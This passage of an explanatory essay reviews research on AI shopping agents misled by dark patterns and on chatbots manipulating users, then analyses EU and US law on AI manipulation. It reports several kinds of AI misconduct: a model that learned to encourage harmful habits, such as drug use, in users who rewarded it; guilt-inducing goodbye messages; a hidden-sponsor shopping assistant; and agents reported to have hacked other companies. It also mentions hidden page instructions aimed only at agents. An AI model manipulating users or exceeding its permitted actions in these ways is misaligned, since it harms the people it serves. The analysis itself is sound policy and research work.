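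An agent needs to search more widely when a marketplace tries to steer its choices. Li and colleagues made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough. On the shopping site, this raised the best-purchase rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in its family, from 11.7% to 66.7%. Putting the same advice in the prompt raised it only to 30%. The full system took 2.6 times as long as the ordinary agent, which may be worthwhile for expensive purchases but not for small ones.

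Companies often propose human supervision as a safeguard. Tang and colleagues tested it with 22 people, who each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Supervised runs avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

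These percentages come from only about 11 people per task in each condition. Part of the gain came from participants who ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which avoided the dark pattern but left the shopping unfinished. People supervising an agent also noticed dark patterns less often than people working alone, partly because they looked only where the agent looked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

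Asking the user for permission doesn't solve this problem. When Operator worked alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. One of those five was a page that made an optional account look compulsory. Only 25% of supervisors avoided creating the account, compared with 40% of people working alone. Some participants regarded compulsory registration as normal, and people who expect it will probably say yes when an agent asks. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agent should show what it checked and which options it considered, so that the user has a basis for deciding.

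### Who is harmed?

If a deceptive web page tricks an AI agent into buying a vase and sharing personal data, the user pays for the vase, loses some privacy, and may never find out because they didn't see the page. Honest sellers also lose if an agent buys a worse product because a marketplace displayed it more prominently. Many customers may use the same model, so a shop that finds a layout that deceives one agent could use it on all of them.

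It is less obvious that anybody has been manipulated, if manipulation means weakening the target's ability to reason about a decision. The user wasn't reasoning about vases at all, and the agent probably can't be wronged. The best comparison is deceiving a buyer's lawyer. The lawyer may lose nothing, but the deception still wrongs the client, who relied on the lawyer's judgement to make the decision.

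Tang and colleagues warn that nobody may take responsibility for the loss. The shop can say the customer's software agreed to the purchase, and the agent's developer can say the user chose to delegate it. They want companies to decide before deployment who is liable, and to keep records of what the agent saw and did.

### Does it help if the agent knows its user?

An agent that knows its user's preferences has a reason to reject unwanted items. If the user model includes "never wants add-ons", the agent should remove the vase. Without that information, it has to guess. But preferences don't help an agent that stops searching before it finds the product that satisfies them. Li and colleagues' agents had precise instructions and still bought the wrong products. On the site with 2,112 products, writing down the user's requirements raised the best-purchase rate only from 0% to 6.7%, while the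 tool for checking the search raised it to 66.7% without written requirements.

Agents can also distort preferences they have received correctly. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only their order. The agent usually bought the best product it had seen on whichever preference came first, doing so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Nothing in the marketplace caused this, but a seller could exploit the same instability by emphasising the feature on which its product wins.

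An agent with a detailed user model also has more information to give away. In the test where a box for sharing information was already ticked, all four agents that Tang and colleagues had built on general-purpose models left it ticked, while the two commercial agents, Operator and Anthropic's, stopped to ask. An agent that has read years of a user's messages could reveal far more to a website with a convincing form than one that holds only a delivery address.

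None of these experiments used an AI agent as the seller. Li and colleagues tested marketplaces with fixed designs and named platforms that adapt to agents as an important next step. Unlike a fixed web page, a selling agent could ask questions and change its pitch in response to the answers. Buying agents may well be vulnerable to this, since language models respond to appeals such as urgency and claimed authority, but how vulnerable they are has not been measured.

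In a hypothetical negotiation, a user would pay up to £300 for a used bicycle, and the seller would accept as little as £200. If neither side reveals its limit, they might settle on £250. If the selling agent asks about the budget and the buying agent answers honestly, the price could rise to £300, and the user would pay £50 more because their own agent helped the seller. Withholding the limit from the buying agent would keep it secret, but the agent would then have no basis for rejecting a price that was too high. A developer could instead keep the limit in a separate program that only accepts or rejects offers, so that the negotiating model has no access to it.

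## Legal limits on manipulation: the EU AI Act and other rules

Companies can change their own policies on manipulation whenever they like, but in the European Union some manipulation by AI is illegal. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans companies from using or selling AI there for certain practices, including harmful manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) and the harmful exploitation of certain vulnerable groups (Article 5(1)(b)). A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

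### The manipulation ban

A system breaks Article 5(1)(a) if it uses a prohibited technique that distorts someone's behaviour and the distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the others. The Act defines none of these terms. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain them but don't bind the courts. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines their autonomy.

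The Commission reads the ban as applying even if no human intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval from the people who rate its replies. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' work on manipulation by AI systems in support of this reading. It makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company took appropriate steps to prevent any significant harm that was likely.

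The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise would not have. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, a test borrowed from consumer law. Manipulation tailored to one person might not affect the average person, so the Commission lets authorities consider particular individuals where necessary. The ban can also protect people who notice the influence but can't resist it, so it could cover an open guilt trip, which the hidden-influence account of manipulation would leave out.

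Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can affect the person whose behaviour changed, someone else or a group. Authorities consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

This requirement leaves manipulation legal when it does people good. In one of the European Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban does not apply because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, the assistant in the midnight example would probably be allowed to appeal to a sister's disappointment to get its user to sleep. Liability under the Act requires process harm that causes, or is likely to cause, outcome harm.

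The ban also allows lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and lets them weigh it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, and personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself. A system that secretly detects shoppers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy would be manipulative. The Commission adds that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits only the manipulator. This is a weak test because an honest seller also profits from a sale, and the smoking chatbot manipulates people for their own benefit.

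### Who counts as vulnerable?

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". An authority has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. It doesn't have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, or that it impaired an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find it harder to protect themselves.

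The social and economic category includes ethnic or religious minorities and people in extreme poverty, and can include people who are heavily in debt or temporarily out of work. The European Commission says it does not include loneliness, which anyone may experience. Being lonely would therefore not qualify the midnight user for protection under this ban, though Article 5(1)(a) might still apply.

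The law protects people who belong to recognised groups, which is a poor match for what a user model can do. An assistant can use one to look for whoever is easiest to influence at a given moment, such as someone who has just had an argument or hasn't slept.

### Three applications

No court seems to have decided a case like the three below, so the table is only an interpretation of the Act and the guidelines.

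| Element | Clinging goodbye messages | Shopping assistant with a secret sponsor | Model that learned to target vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Probably met | Met if the assistant seems impartial | Probably met |
| Protected vulnerability (5(1)(b) only) | Missing for lonely adults, met for children | Usually missing | Doubtful |
| Distorted behaviour | Doubtful | Probably met | Met if users follow the advice |
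| Significant harm | Missing for one goodbye | Missing for most purchases | Met for drug use or ruinous gambling |

A companion app that responds to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hold them back is probably using a manipulative technique. It is deceptive for the chatbot to say it has one more thing to tell the user if it doesn't. The effect on behaviour is less clear. In the experiments described earlier, people stayed longer, but most of them repeated that they were leaving, which suggests that they could still decide for themselves.

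Harm would be harder to prove, since the most effective message took up only about 82 seconds of people's time. An authority would have to show that such messages, together with the rest of the app's design, made users dependent. In the European Commission's examples, a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and may drive some of them to suicide could break the ban, but one that is merely more engaging because it seems human does not. A case involving a 15-year-old would be easier, because the Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age and the Commission recognises that children form attachments to AI more readily.

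A shopping assistant with a secret sponsor deceives its users if it presents its recommendations as impartial. It probably also distorts their choices, since advisers with hidden goals moved many people towards worse products in experiments with imaginary purchases. But paying €30 too much for a fitness tracker is not significant harm. The same assistant could break the ban if it sold someone a fraudulent investment, and Article 5(1)(b) could apply if it pushed expensive loans at people because they were already in debt.

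The ban fits the third case best. In the simulation of training on user approval, a model learned to encourage the harmful habits of the few users who rewarded it. This is close to the Commission's description of how a system can learn to manipulate. Telling someone who is trying to quit methamphetamine to take a small dose is likely to cause significant harm. An authority would need to consider the targeted users, because the average user would get good advice. Gullibility is not a protected vulnerability, though a severe addiction might count as a disability.

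The developer's best defence would be that the manipulation was incidental and that it had taken appropriate precautions. It could cite clean results on standard sycophancy tests, although these tests also missed the problem in the simulation. The defence is weaker now that the simulation results have been published, in 2024, because a developer that trains on users' ratings can reasonably foresee the risk.

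### No public manipulation cases yet

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), member states said they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. The Commission concluded that the bans already covered the most harmful dark patterns made possible by AI, and might cover the most harmful therapy chatbots. It promised to monitor the rest.

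There seems to have been no public case under either manipulation ban by early December 2026. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Act's first enforcement test does not concern manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

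Four months is a short time for a new law, but manipulation will also be hard to prove. In a European Policy Centre paper, *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) points out that manipulation happens in private conversations, affects users unequally and may appear only after months of use. Regulators mostly lack the records that companies hold. Goutbeek also thinks an authority would have to prove intent. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would not, but a court could still require such proof because the Act includes the word "purposefully".

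Goutbeek proposes an independent body to test companion chatbots, modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. When Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100 one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Chatbots are harder to test than cars because they can treat each user differently. To catch a model that targets vulnerable people, the body would have to hold long conversations with it while posing as many kinds of users.

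### The dispute over significant harm

Critics of the harm threshold say it misses harms that are small for each person but large in total. Suppose a shopping assistant gets five million people to overspend by €2 a month. Together they lose €120 million a year, but none of them suffers significant harm. A criminal whose chatbot defrauds 50 people of €20,000 each takes only €1 million, but the harm to each victim clearly meets the threshold.

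Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, and the European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant. But the Commission says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", which seems to prevent an authority from adding up trivial losses across many people.

Goutbeek extends the criticism to politics. A company that could steer millions of people's choices about which party to vote for or which brand to buy would gain a great deal of power. A test based on harm to individuals would not cover this, because being persuaded to make a different choice doesn't in itself harm anyone.

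Defenders of the harm threshold answer that banning the process alone would also cover ordinary advertising. Advertisers routinely appeal to vanity and fear, and a price of €9.99 exploits a quirk in how people read numbers. Without the threshold, a fine of 7% of turnover could depend on whether an official thought an advert bypassed people's reasoning, and even experts struggle to agree on such judgements. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's heaviest fines.

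The defenders are right about a general ban on manipulative processes, but their argument doesn't rule out bans on particular practices. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and advertising has survived under it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a ban added to Article 5 that, as quoted, contains no harm test. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers could write equally specific rules against chatbot replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, or against paid influence on a chatbot's answers. Goutbeek suggests both rules. An authority could enforce such rules without defining manipulation or measuring the harm from each conversation.

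### Other European rules

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, covers some of what Article 5 misses. It applies when a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken. Commission guidance from 2021 counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, so a message that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye might break the directive. Hiding a sponsor is a clearer violation, because the directive forbids traders from concealing the commercial purpose of what they show consumers when this is likely to change their decision.

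Enforcement has been weak. Goutbeek cites a 2024 review in which the Commission found these rules neither clear nor effective enough against dark patterns. The Commission estimated that illegal commercial practices online cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That is about €18 for each person in the EU, a loss few victims would bother to complain about.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans dark patterns more directly. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely, and it too applies even without significant harm. But it doesn't apply to practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers. It also covers only online platforms, defined as services that store information from users and distribute it to the public. A private chat with an assistant doesn't fit that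 definition well, though an app where users publish characters for others to talk to might partly fit.

Very large platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the risks that their services create for society. The EU designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to face these duties, with a deadline at the end of November (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). How much this helps depends on which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. In April the Commission was considering whether to designate its search feature, and Goutbeek warned that this would leave out conversations in which people treat ChatGPT as a companion.

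The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce. Unlike Article 5, it calls for developers to look for this risk before anyone has been harmed. Goutbeek argues that the code should say clearly that it covers models influencing their own users, because its wording concentrates on people who misuse a model to influence others. Goutbeek also notes that these obligations depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, even though people have become deeply attached to much weaker models.

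The proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations. It would ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports fines of up to 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses. Users would also be able to turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

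*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in losses to consumers each year. This figure includes the value of lost time, which is the main harm from messages that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, and which Article 5 barely covers. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. An off switch illustrates the problem, because the people who most need it may be the least likely to use it.

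### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5 of the EU AI Act. California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with suicide and with users who mistake the chatbot for a person.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators need a protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Operators need a protocol that includes referral to crisis services |
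| Saying that the chatbot is not human | When a reasonable person could be misled, with reminders every three hours for known minors | At the start, then every three hours in long conversations |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law bans messages that discourage users from leaving. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. The reminders can correct a false belief that the chatbot is a person, but they do little against emotional pressure, which can work on users who already know it isn't.

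The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any industry. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Since 1980, FTC policy has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial. American law therefore allows small harms to be added up across people, which the guidelines on Article 5 seem to exclude, so the five million overcharged shoppers would have a stronger case in the United States.

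The FTC has used these powers against dark patterns. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.ai, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. Receiving such an order doesn't mean the FTC has accused a company of breaking the law.

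Private lawsuits do make such accusations. Goutbeek describes the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT responded to his plan with encouragement instead of concern. At least seven more suits related to suicide had followed by April 2026. OpenAI says such replies appear only in long conversations, where its safeguards are less effective.

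Proving that a company misled the public about its chatbot may be easier than proving that the chatbot manipulated someone. A court can compare the company's statements with what the company knew, without deciding how a conversation affected anyone's reasoning. But this approach would do little against a company that made no promises about safety.

### When the agent is deceived

None of these laws clearly protects someone whose AI agent was deceived. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, and an agent is not a person. If the agent passed on false information from a shop and the user approved a purchase because of it, a lawyer could argue that the user's own decision was distorted. If the agent bought the product without asking, there may be no user decision to distort. The ban also covers only AI systems, and most deceptive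 web pages aren't AI systems, so it would not apply to most shops that use them.

Consumer law works better when it regulates what the seller does, regardless of who was fooled. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a shop needs the customer's express consent for extra payments. If it relied on a preselected option that the customer had to reject, the customer can get the money back. A European whose AI agent ordered flowers and left a preselected vase in the order could therefore reclaim the vase's price without showing that anyone was manipulated, provided they noticed the charge.

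A false claim about a product can still be illegal if it would mislead an average human shopper, even though only an AI agent read it. This standard leaves the widest gap for tricks that work only on agents, such as instructions in a page's code that people never see, because the average consumer would not read them and so would not be misled. The FTC's unfairness rule may suit such cases better, since it requires that consumers suffered an injury they couldn't reasonably avoid, but not that anyone was deceived.

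The Digital Fairness Act might settle the question in Europe, because the proposal addresses AI agents that act for consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect those consumers well. A simple solution would be to treat deceiving a customer's agent as deceiving the customer. Courts would still have to decide which mistakes are the seller's fault, since an agent can also misread an honest page.
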